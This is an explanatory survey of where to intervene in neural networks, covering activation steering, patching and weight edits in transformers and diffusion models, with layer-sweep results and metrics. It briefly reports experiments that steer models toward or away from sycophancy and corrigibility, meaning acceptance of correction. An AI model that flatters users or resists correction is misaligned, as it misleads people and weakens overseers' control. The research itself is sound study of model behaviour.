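# Where to intervene in a neural network, and why the choice of layer matters

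## What does it mean to intervene in a network, and which places can be chosen?

A neural network computes its output from an input using two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are intermediate results that the network computes anew on each run. Intervening in a trained network means directly changing some of these numbers to change the output. Researchers might do this to make a chatbot flatter its users less, to correct an answer that is out of date, or to stop an image generator from drawing nearly every doctor as a man.

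These methods are attractive partly because they take little computing time. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reports that building a vector to shift a chat model's behavior took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning (further training on new examples) took ten minutes on two. But researchers still have to choose where to intervene. A large model has dozens of layers, each layer has several parts, and each part produces a separate activation for every word of the text or every region of the picture. Experiments can show how much the choice of place matters, and whether tests that locate a piece of information in a model also identify the best place to change it.

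### Inside a language transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands long in a large one. The vectors, one per token position, then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model from Meta that steering research still uses heavily, has 32 layers, and GPT-3 had 96. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities for the next token.

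A layer doesn't replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore describe the running total at each position as a residual stream, through which all the layers communicate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the arithmetic of one layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, it comes to

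h_out = h_in + a + m, where a = Attn(h_in) and m = MLP(h_in + a).

At any depth, the stream equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Anything a layer or a researcher adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it.

The term a comes from the attention module, which consists of several heads that work side by side, each adding its own contribution. A head moves information from one token position to another (in a language model, only from earlier positions to later ones), and it works in a narrow slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 numbers wide. The term m comes from the MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector out to a greater width, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies it back down. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the division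 of labor with the Golden Gate Bridge. Attention heads bring the features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and an MLP there combines them into a feature for the bridge. Attention usually comes first, but *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes that GPT-J, an open model often used in research on editing facts, runs the two modules in parallel.

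An intervention can thus act on the residual stream after a given layer, on the whole output of an attention module or an MLP, or on a single head. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, and the choice of token position adds further options.

### Inside an image generator

Text-to-image diffusion models generate images by removing noise. In training, developers add random noise to real images and teach a denoising network to predict that noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, then estimates the noise and removes some of it at each step, taking anywhere from one step to a thousand. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved this process out of pixel space. An encoder compresses images into a smaller grid called the latent, the network does all the denoising on that grid, and a decoder turns the finished latent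 into pixels. Stable Diffusion, the family of open models used in much of the research on intervening in image generators, works this way.

In Stable Diffusion, the prompt enters through a text encoder, which is a small transformer. According to *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the encoder has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP, and the denoising network has 70 layers.

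That denoising network is a U-Net. Its down blocks shrink the latent grid in stages, its middle block works at the smallest size (the bottleneck), and its up blocks enlarge the grid again. Skip connections carry the results of the down blocks directly to the up blocks, so fine detail doesn't have to pass through the bottleneck. A change to the middle block doesn't affect what the skip connections carry, at least within that denoising step.

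Many of the blocks contain self-attention and cross-attention layers as well as convolutional layers. In self-attention, each position in the image grid draws on the other positions. In cross-attention, each position draws on the prompt. The module computes a query for each position and a key and a value for each prompt token, then gives each position a mix of the values, with more weight on tokens whose keys better match its query. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) count 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention to the prompt in the U-Net of SDXL Turbo, a fast model related to Stable Diffusion, in *One-Step is Enough*. Each block is a stack of several self-attention, cross-attention and MLP layers.

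Intervening in a U-Net means choosing a layer and a module, as in a language model, but with regions of the image in place of token positions. Surkov and colleagues built a tool that lets a user paint a mask and change only the activations under it. Researchers can also choose the denoising step. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) did not start steering until the step where they could predict an attribute from the activations clearly better than chance. Many models run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and amplify the difference between the two, so researchers can also choose which pass to change. When Surkov and colleagues added the same vector in both passes, the effects worked against each other, so in the SDXL base model they added it in the pass with the prompt and subtracted it in the other.

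A diffusion transformer sends patches of the latent through a stack of transformer blocks of constant width, without the U-Net's narrowing and widening. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) presented this design, which has since replaced the U-Net in advanced models, according to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025). In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) ran their steering experiments on FLUX.1, which has 19 blocks with separate streams for text and image, followed by 38 with a single stream. The model processes a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image as 4,096 patches.

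### Adding, replacing and rewriting

Adding a vector to an activation, which researchers call steering, is the least invasive intervention. The network runs as usual up to the chosen site, the researcher's code adds a fixed vector to the activation there, and the remaining layers process the sum. Removing the code restores the original model.

Replacing an activation is more drastic, since it discards what the network computed at the site. The new value usually comes from a run on another input. For example, a researcher can take the activation at some layer from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and write it into the same layer in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the site carries information about the landmark. The replacement can also be zeros. Butt and colleagues removed everything that block 18 of FLUX.1 adds to the image stream, and the pictures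 no longer showed the curly hair, facial expression or season in the prompt. The later blocks did not make up for the loss. Researchers mostly use replacement for diagnosis. Its best-known form is causal tracing, which restores one clean activation in a run on corrupted input.

A weight edit changes the model permanently. Barez and colleagues describe ROME and MEMIT, two methods that find MLP modules that seem to hold a fact and alter their weights so that the model gives a different answer. Basu and colleagues use a direct formula to edit the text encoder of Stable Diffusion in under a second, for example to remove a copyrighted style. Fine-tuning a few selected layers also changes the model permanently, but takes longer.

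Steering can be equivalent to weight editing. In the standard design, an MLP's last step is to add a constant vector, its bias, so permanently adding a steering vector to the MLP's output at every position is identical to adding that vector to the bias. In practice, the advantage of steering is that an operator can limit it to one request, one token position or one corner of an image, while a weight edit affects everything the model processes afterward.

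### Where the steering vector comes from

Write h for the activation at the chosen site and v for the steering vector. Steering replaces h with

h' = h + alpha v.

The multiplier alpha is the steering strength. At zero the model runs unchanged, larger values push harder, and negative values push the opposite way.

The most common recipe for v subtracts one average from another. Panickssery and colleagues used two-option questions about a behavior, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. They ran each question through Llama 2 Chat twice, once with each answer letter appended, and recorded the residual stream at the answer letter. The steering vector is then

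v = (mean of h with the wanted answer) − (mean of h with the unwanted answer).

Suppose the stream were only three numbers wide and there were just two questions. With the wanted answer, the activations are (2, 1, 0) for one question and (4, 1, 2) for the other, which average to (3, 1, 1). With the unwanted answer, they are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2), which average to (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (2, −1, 0). If a new prompt produces h = (0, 4, 5), the later layers receive (2, 3, 5) at alpha = 1, (4, 2, 5) at alpha = 2, and (−2, 5, 5) at alpha = −1. The third number stays at 5 because the third activation differs between the two questions but not between the two answers, so the subtraction removes it. This is why the method uses matched pairs. The arithmetic is the same in Llama 2 7B, where the vectors are 4,096 numbers long.

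Using pairs doesn't remove everything irrelevant from v. If the wanted answer were always (A), v would partly encode the letter A. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried the recipe on 40 datasets and shuffled the letters to prevent this. They still found that many vectors worked better when the wanted answer had one letter than when it had the other.

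Values of alpha are not directly comparable across studies, because the studies scale the vector v differently and add it at different positions. Panickssery and colleagues rescale their vectors to a common size across behaviors, while Zaleska and colleagues take v from the weights of a trained classifier and shrink it to length 1. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, while Tan and colleagues add it only at the last token. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that adding it at every one of these tokens limits how large alpha can be before the text deteriorates.

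### Measuring the effect and the damage

For multiple-choice questions, the simplest measure of efficacy is the probability the model assigns to the answer showing the behavior. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B Chat at layer 13 with a vector for corrigibility, roughly the willingness to accept correction. The probability of the corrigible answer was 0.45 at alpha = −1, 0.57 without steering and 0.83 at alpha = 1. With a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60 at the same settings, so steering in either direction lowered it slightly.

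Tan and colleagues summarize such a series with one number, which they call steerability. For each prompt, they subtract the logit of the unwanted answer from the logit of the wanted one. They average this difference over the dataset at each of seven values of alpha from −1.5 to 1.5, then fit a straight line whose slope is the steerability. The same fit to the probabilities above gives a slope of 0.19 per unit of alpha for corrigibility and 0.02 for sycophancy. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) subtract log-probabilities instead of logits, which gives the same difference because the softmax's normalizing term cancels.

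A negative slope means that the vector shifts the preference opposite to the intended direction, and an average can hide many such inputs. In several of Tan and colleagues' datasets, almost half of the inputs moved the wrong way. For this reason, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also reports the share of inputs whose preference falls when steered, and Gadgil and colleagues report the share with a positive slope.

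These numbers don't measure whether the model can still write a coherent paragraph, which Panickssery and colleagues checked separately. Human readers and GPT-4 both rated free-form answers worse at larger multipliers, so the researchers limited alpha. To look for lost abilities, they used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, cut down to two options per question. The unsteered 13B model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. They judge that steering does not significantly affect this score, which is fair for adding vectors, since six of the seven scores stayed within 0.02 of the unsteered score. Subtracting vectors did more harm. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the score to 0.57, and since blind guessing earns 0.50 on a two-option test, the model lost almost half of its margin over chance.

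Measures for images mostly use CLIP, which has one encoder for pictures and one for text and places a picture close to its caption. The CLIP score, or CLIP-T, is the cosine similarity between the encodings of a picture and its prompt, so it measures how well the two match. CLIP-I compares two pictures, but papers differ in which two. *SteeringDiffusion* (2026) compares the steered picture with the unsteered one, so a high value means that little has changed. Butt and colleagues compare the steered picture with the one the model makes when the prompt explicitly asks for the attribute, so a high value means that steering has worked.

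LPIPS is a distance between two pictures that approximates how different they look to a person. The LPIPS distance between the steered and unsteered pictures is a crude measure of unwanted changes, because it also counts the wanted change.

FID (Fréchet inception distance) judges whole sets of pictures. It summarizes the encoded features of each set by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and computes

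FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A lower score is better because it means the generated pictures are statistically closer to real ones (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). The score depends on the reference set, so scores from different sets are not comparable. Zaleska and colleagues used a collection of face photographs, against which Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores 120 before any intervention. Butt and colleagues used pictures that their own model generates from explicit prompts, and got 47.9 for ordinary steering.

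Work on bias also uses Fairness Discrepancy, the distance between the mix of people researchers want in the pictures and the mix a classifier counts. If the target is half men and half women and the model draws 90% men, the value is 0.57. Zaleska and colleagues report 0.564 for gender in unsteered Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Efficacy and damage have to be judged together. Surkov and colleagues plot one against the other, measuring efficacy by CLIP similarity to the edited prompt and damage by LPIPS to the original. Butt and colleagues found that intermediate attributes, such as wavy hair between straight and coily, lie off the straight line that h + alpha v follows, so they also steered along a curve. On FLUX.1-schnell in one step, the curve produced more of the intended change with less damage. It raised directional CLIP, which measures whether the picture changed in the same direction as the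 words, from 0.108 to 0.170, while LPIPS fell from 0.243 to 0.228 and FID from 47.9 to 28.6. Comparisons between layers can be less clear-cut, because a layer where the vector has little effect may match another layer's efficacy at a larger alpha but do more damage.

Researchers often use two tools to choose a site. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read an attribute from the activations of one layer. If it succeeds, the information is present in that layer, but the network may not use it. A layer sweep applies the same kind of intervention at each layer and compares the results. Panickssery and colleagues ran their sweep with the strength alpha fixed at 1 and −1, and they acknowledge that different layers might need different strengths, which a sweep at one strength cannot reveal.

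## Why does the same push have different effects at different depths?

Adding the same vector at the same strength usually has different effects at different layers of a language model, for example at layer 5 and at layer 25. Some of the reasons follow from the network's arithmetic and hold for any model of the same design. Researchers proposed other explanations after seeing their results, and the evidence for those is weaker.

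### The residual stream gets longer

Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream's length, or norm, tends to grow with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length after L layers is L. The stream is then about √L long, which is 2 after four layers and 6 after thirty-six.

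In real models, the norm can grow exponentially with depth rather than as √L. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports exponential growth in every model it tested, at rates that differed even within one model family. Exponential growth eventually outpaces √L, so the layers' outputs in these models must get longer with depth or point partly in the same direction. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analyzed, the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B.

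Length matters because most current language models normalize the stream before each module. Leaving out some learned weights, the usual formula is

norm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖,

where d is the width of the stream and ‖h‖ its length. The module receives the direction of h and nothing about its length.

Suppose a researcher adds a vector v of length 10 at right angles to h. If h is also 10 long, the sum is 14.1 long and points 45 degrees away from h. After normalization, the original content is 71% of the size it would have been without v, and v makes up an equally large part of what the next module receives. If h is 100 long, the sum is 100.5 long and points less than 6 degrees away from h. The original content keeps 99.5% of its size, and v is only a tenth as large. The next module therefore receives about a seventh as much of v as in the first case, although the researcher added the same vector.

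A push along h changes only its length, so normalization removes the change before the next module. The change remains in the stream, however, and the longer vector reduces the relative effect of whatever later layers add. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) displaced activations by a distance of 5.0, either by turning them or by changing their length. At the final layer, the displacement was 123.8 for turning and 38.9 for changing length. These are absolute distances, so part of the growth may only reflect longer vectors in the stream, but that wouldn't explain the threefold gap.

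To compare pushes across layers, one therefore needs their relative size. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines it as

η = |alpha| · m / r,

where m is the average length of the steering vectors at a layer and r is the average length of the unsteered stream there. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) builds the correction into the steering itself. It shrinks v to length 1 and adds alpha · ‖h‖ · v, so that alpha = 0.1 always means a tenth of the current activation's length. With one fixed raw alpha, the paper warns, the edit could be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another.

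A raw alpha of 1 becomes weaker with depth if the vector has a fixed length. But researchers who subtract average activations usually compute a new vector at each layer, and those vectors can lengthen along with the stream. If m rises from 5 to 20 while r rises from 50 to 200, η stays at 0.1. *Angular Steering* found that the activations for harmful and harmless prompts move apart with depth, so in principle the relative push could grow.

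Norm growth also doesn't explain everything that researchers attribute to it. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that large steering coefficients in Gemma 2 2B lowered exam accuracy mainly at early layers, and cited the growing norm as the reason identical coefficients have different effects. Norm growth does make the same push relatively larger at early layers. But if this model's norm grows only by a factor of about 1.5, as *Intrinsic Structure* measured, an early push is only about 1.5 times as large as a late one relative to the norm, which seems too small a difference to explain the whole effect.

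Relative size also affects the damage, because the response to alpha is nonlinear. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyzed a simplified model that assigns a vector to each context and converts it directly into token probabilities. As alpha increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens outside the wanted concept peak at a smaller alpha than tokens within it, so there is a range of alpha where steering works before the output collapses onto a few tokens. Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory. A sweep that uses the same alpha at every layer can therefore test one layer before its peak and another well past it.

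As alpha grows, norm(h + alpha v) approaches norm(v), so the input that later modules receive at that position depends less and less on the prompt. Normalization also fixes the length of that input, which keeps the modules' outputs bounded, and alpha v eventually becomes much larger than those outputs too. In the limit, the model makes the same prediction for every prompt. A layer where the residual stream vector h is shorter gets close to this limit at a smaller alpha.

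### What the remaining layers do to a push

Equalizing the relative size still doesn't equalize the effect, since a push at layer 5 passes through different computations from a push at layer 25. Let F be everything after the chosen site, so that F turns an activation h into logits. For a small push,

F(h + alpha v) ≈ F(h) + alpha J v.

J is the Jacobian of the remaining layers, a table of derivatives with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the stream. Each entry gives the rate at which a token's logit changes as that number increases. Intervening at a different layer changes which layers remain, which changes F and therefore J.

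A network with two layers is enough to show the difference. Both layers end in a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Say the first layer outputs h = (2, 1). The second computes

g = (ReLU(h₁), ReLU(h₂ − 4)) = (2, 0),

and the output is y = g₁ + g₂ = 2. The push is v = (0, 1) with alpha = 1. Added after the second layer, it gives g = (2, 1) and y = 3. Added after the first, it gives h = (2, 2), the second unit computes ReLU(−2) = 0, and y stays at 2. The ReLU has cut the push off. In terms of the formula, J is (1, 1) at the later site and (1, 0) at the earlier one, so J v is 1 and 0.

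Different weights can reverse the order. If the second unit computes ReLU(3h₂ − 2), y starts at 3. The push after the second layer raises it to 4, while the push after the first layer raises it to 6. Whether the earlier or later push has the larger effect therefore depends on the weights. It also depends on the prompt, because the input determines which ReLUs are on.

The same example shows where the approximation fails. With the first set of weights and a push of alpha = 4 after the first layer, h₂ is 5, the second unit switches on, and y rises to 3, although J at the starting point predicted no change.

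In a transformer, unlike in this toy network, a push can't simply be blocked. The residual stream carries v onward even if no later module responds to it. From the site at layer ℓ to the final stream, the Jacobian at one token position is a product with one factor per layer,

(I + A_L) … (I + A_ℓ₊₁),

where the identity matrix I passes the push along unchanged and A_k is layer k's response to it. If every A were zero, a vector of length 10 would arrive with length 10 from any layer and shift the logits by the same amount. To first order, then, any difference between the effects of one fixed vector at two layers comes from how the modules in between respond.

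This is where the length of the stream comes back in. Differentiating the normalization formula gives

(√d / ‖h‖) · (I − ĥĥᵀ),

where ĥ is h shrunk to length 1. The bracket removes the part of the push that points along h. The factor in front shrinks as the stream lengthens, so each layer's response weakens with depth unless larger weights make up for it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) cites a related argument, that the derivatives of deep transformer blocks approach the identity. A late push would then reach the output much as the researcher added it. An early push passes through more layers that respond strongly, and they can amplify it, turn it or cancel it.

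Measurements show amplification in at least some models. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), learned steering vectors turned the last token's activation by about 12 degrees at the steering layer, and the angle grew to more than 40 degrees by the final layer. Angle is a better measure than distance here because a longer activation vector doesn't inflate it. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found that steering sentiment in a diffusion language model had less effect in later layers, even though probes read sentiment best there. The paper attributes this to having fewer blocks left to amplify the push. That is plausible, but the experiment used the same range of strengths at every depth, so differences in the push's size relative to the activation could have contributed.

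The Jacobian also says something about collateral damage. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) uses it to bound how far an added vector can shift the model's output distribution. The usual measure of that shift is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For a small push it is approximately

½ alpha² (J v)ᵀ S (J v),

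where S is a matrix computed from the current token probabilities. *FishBack* (2026) uses this expression to find the direction that achieves a given change in a concept with the least change to everything else. On two models with 8 billion parameters, at early and middle layers, it reduced the off-target KL divergence by median factors of 1.8 to 3.6 against individual steering baselines at the same change in the concept. The tests covered only three concepts, all to do with verb forms, so they are a narrow confirmation that J captures real side effects.

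J is specific to one prompt, but a researcher choosing a layer wants something that holds for many. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages the Jacobian from each layer to the final one over a thousand prompts, and uses the result to list the words that an activation tends to make the model produce. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) objects that a Jacobian is accurate only near the point where it is computed, and that an average of many need not behave like any of them. The problem is probably worse when the layers are far apart. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) predicted a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's with a single linear map plus a constant, and the fit in Gemma-2-9B got worse as the gap between the layers widened.

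### Too early and too late

The stream also holds different information at different depths. In the first layers, the model has barely begun to combine tokens into words and phrases. A vector built there by contrasting two sets of prompts may mostly reflect the prompts' wording, and later modules may not respond to it as they would to the intended concept.

At the other end of the network, little computation is left to influence. Apart from the final normalization, steering after the last layer adds the same vector, alpha W v, to the logits for every prompt, where W is the matrix that converts the stream into logits. This can make a word such as "sorry" more likely everywhere, but it can't change how the model arrives at a refusal. Both limits are clear at the extremes, but experiments are needed to show how far they extend into the network.

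Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed single layers or swapped neighboring ones in eight models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. The first layer was the main exception, as removing or swapping it spread the predictions thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in the Pythia models but had little effect on the GPT-2 models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also found that only the first layer was crucial.

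From these results and others, Lad and colleagues propose that inference has four stages:

| Proposed stage | What the layers do | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighboring tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on the previous five tokens; removing the first layer is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the context | Probes improve, but the stream hardly moves toward a next token |
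| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | From about halfway, neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that no longer help | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Lad and colleagues measured the effects of deleting layers, but the stages are a hypothesis, and they say that the boundaries are fuzzy and stages can overlap. If the stages are roughly right, feature engineering is the natural place to steer, because the model has represented the concept but hasn't yet settled on the next token. The paper cites earlier steering and patching experiments on sentiment and truth that worked best at those depths. The middle layers' robustness to deletion also suggests that the exact choice among neighboring layers may not matter much, though a model that tolerates the loss of any one of them may not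 respond equally to a vector added at each.

Experiments on a much larger model also point to a change near the middle. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. The layers' contributions relative to the residual stream dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, but it still affected the current prediction. It had almost no effect on later tokens, except for some layers at the very top.

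A push in a late layer at one token position will probably change that token but have little effect on later ones, except where the changed word influences them. Researchers who add the vector at every generated token avoid this problem.

*Verbalizable Representations* found a similar order in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model, its averaged Jacobians gave noisy, mostly uninterpretable lists of words. The next layers gave coherent concepts, and the final few gave the predicted next token. The first third may well contain usable information that this method can't express as single words.

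*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) complicates the idea of unready layers. It used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematical reasoning at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and performance was similar across layers. Vectors added anywhere from layer 0 to layer 26 also produced similar average shifts at the final layer, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75, although they seemed to work through different mechanisms. Unlike subtracting averages, training can fit a vector to whatever the later layers respond to. Some layers may therefore look unsuitable only because subtracting averages, the usual method, finds a poor vector there.

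### Later layers can undo a change

A layer's response can also oppose the push, so that less of it reaches the output. The best-known evidence for this comes from experiments that remove part of a model's computation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original answer.

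In examples from McGrath and colleagues, knocking out one attention layer made a later one contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally push down the logit of the leading token, pushed it down less after the knockout. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing an attention layer that had been adding 2.0 to the answer's logit would lower that logit by only about 0.6. At layer 23, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. This model had been trained without dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network during training), so it could not have learned to compensate from dropout.

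If the late MLPs suppress the leading token more when an attention layer promotes it more, they might also suppress a token that a steering vector promotes. This is an extrapolation from the knockout results, which included no steering. The Hydra effect is weaker evidence that the network counteracts steering, because a mechanism that fills in for a missing signal need not react to an extra one.

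*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) tested an added push directly, in language models that generate text by diffusion. Probes can read from the activations how far generation has advanced. Later layers corrected most of a shift made to this reading at layer 6, and by the final blocks the reading was nearly the same as in an unsteered run. Extreme pushes left a lasting difference. This result does not necessarily contradict the growing angle in *One Model, Many Minds*, because a probe measures one attribute, while the angle reflects every change in the activation. A model could therefore restore the attribute and still end up in a different state. The two papers also used different models and vectors.

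Models sometimes also correct for steering in the text they generate. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them toward an unrelated topic. They took their steering directions from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that are often interpretable. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability and steered toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation. The model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses, while four smaller models did so in less than 1%. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 responses without steering.

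Much of this doesn't require later layers to detect the push. An unsteered copy of the model, given the beginning of an off-topic answer, restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. Off-topic text alone is therefore enough to trigger some restarts. Staying on topic afterward is harder to explain. With steering still on, continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 with no text before them, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 after the model's own corrected text. The correction helps for some reason beyond being on topic, but the paper doesn't establish whether that reason is its wording or some internal mechanism.

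The autoencoder for Llama-3.3-70B came from layer 50, but McKenzie and colleagues added its directions at layer 33, about 41% of the way through the model, because this gave "higher-quality results" with more interpretable resistance. They hypothesize that an earlier push leaves more computation in which the model can process and perhaps correct it. They give no figures comparing the two layers, and they acknowledge that choosing a layer for its favorable results could introduce bias. They wanted to observe a model resisting, so layer 33 could be the worse choice for someone who wants steering to succeed.

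### How a U-Net can bypass a change

In a transformer, later layers can compensate for a push only by responding to it. In a U-Net, a change at the bottleneck can lose much of its effect without any such response, because the up blocks receive b through the bottleneck and s through the skip connections, and adding alpha v to b leaves s unchanged.

In a transformer, the residual connection carries the researcher's change forward to the output, whereas the long skip connections of a U-Net carry an unchanged copy of the information past the site of the change. Suppose an up block computes some attribute of the image as 0.2b + 0.8s, where b arrives through the bottleneck and s through a skip connection, and both are 1. Reversing b to −1 lowers the result only from 1 to 0.6. Reversing the attribute in a down block, before the paths divide, changes both inputs to −1, so the result becomes −1.

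In the next denoising step, the down blocks process a slightly different latent, so from then on the skip connections also carry some effects of the change. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a model that generates an image in a single step, because there is no next step.

All this follows from the wiring, but the weights of 0.2 and 0.8 are invented. In a real U-Net the split will differ by attribute. The overall subject of a picture may depend heavily on the bottleneck, while texture and sharp edges probably rely more on the skip connections. The nearest evidence on removing parts comes from image classifiers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions* recounts that networks with skip connections tolerate the loss of a layer, unlike convolutional networks without them. Those connections span only short stretches of a network, so the result makes the bypass plausible but doesn't show how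 large it is. Measuring its size requires comparing blocks of an actual image generator.

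## How much do the effect and the damage change with the layer in language models?

Researchers have run many layer sweeps on language models, mostly by adding vectors to the residual stream. In nearly every sweep, some layers work far better than others, but the depth of the best layers varies between models. Few sweeps also record the damage at each layer.

### Where the middle-layer rule comes from

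Many researchers steer at or a little before the middle of the network, largely because of work by Panickssery and colleagues, whose method is called Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). For each of seven behaviors, they built a separate vector at every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 2 13B Chat. They added each vector with a multiplier of 1 and then −1, and measured the effect on 50 held-out multiple-choice questions. The effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbors in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model, which has 40 layers. If the first layer has depth 0 and the last has depth 1, layer 13 is at 0.42 in the 7B model, and layers 14 and 15 are at 0.36 and 0.38 in the 13B model.

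Other results in the paper may explain why earlier layers did worse. Panickssery and colleagues projected the activations at the answer letters onto two dimensions. About a third of the way through the network, answers that showed a behavior began to separate from answers that didn't, often suddenly. For refusal in the 7B model, the separation appeared at layer 10 but not at layer 9. A vector built from a layer before the separation probably captures little of the behavior.

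Panickssery and colleagues also added the layer 13 vector at other layers. It still worked, and at some earlier layers it worked better than at layer 13, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The stronger effect at earlier layers could come from relative size, since the vector kept its length while the residual stream is shorter there. Relative size doesn't easily explain the steep drop, because the stream usually lengthens gradually. The researchers suggest that by layer 17 the model may already have used the information, so changing it no longer has much effect.

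The sweep measured only efficacy. The MMLU test for lost abilities used only layer 14 of the 13B model, so it can't show whether intervening at a different layer would have done less harm.

### Where newer sweeps find the best layer

Raj applied the CAA recipe to the same seven behaviors in four models from three families. In each sweep, Raj tried every layer at multipliers of 1 and −1, then tried multipliers from −2 to 2 on the nine layers around the best one. The best layer was the one with the largest combined gain from steering toward the behavior and away from it. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the best layers were 11 to 13, close to the original result.

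*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) finds that the best layer is 15 in the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 29 in the one with 70 billion. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the best results at layer 32 when steering Qwen3.6-27B toward honesty and compassion. Even at that layer, steering by a fixed amount reduced coherence at higher strengths.

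*CLaS-Bench* (2026) instead tests whether an intervention can make a model answer in a chosen language without an instruction to do so in the prompt. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages.

| Model | Target | Best layer | Depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Seven behaviors | 13 | 0.42 | Panickssery and colleagues |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Seven behaviors | 14–15 | 0.36–0.38 | Panickssery and colleagues |
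| Llama 2 7B Chat | Seven behaviors | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 | Raj |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Seven behaviors | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 | Raj |
| Mistral 7B | Seven behaviors | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 | Raj |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Seven behaviors | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 | Raj |
| Llama 8B | Multiple-choice behaviors | 15 | 0.48 | *Patterns and Mechanisms* |
| Llama 70B | Multiple-choice behaviors | 29 | 0.37 | *Patterns and Mechanisms* |
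| Qwen3.6 27B | Honesty, compassion | 32 | 0.51 | *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Output language | 20 | 0.65 | *CLaS-Bench* |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Output language | 4 | 0.13 | *CLaS-Bench* |

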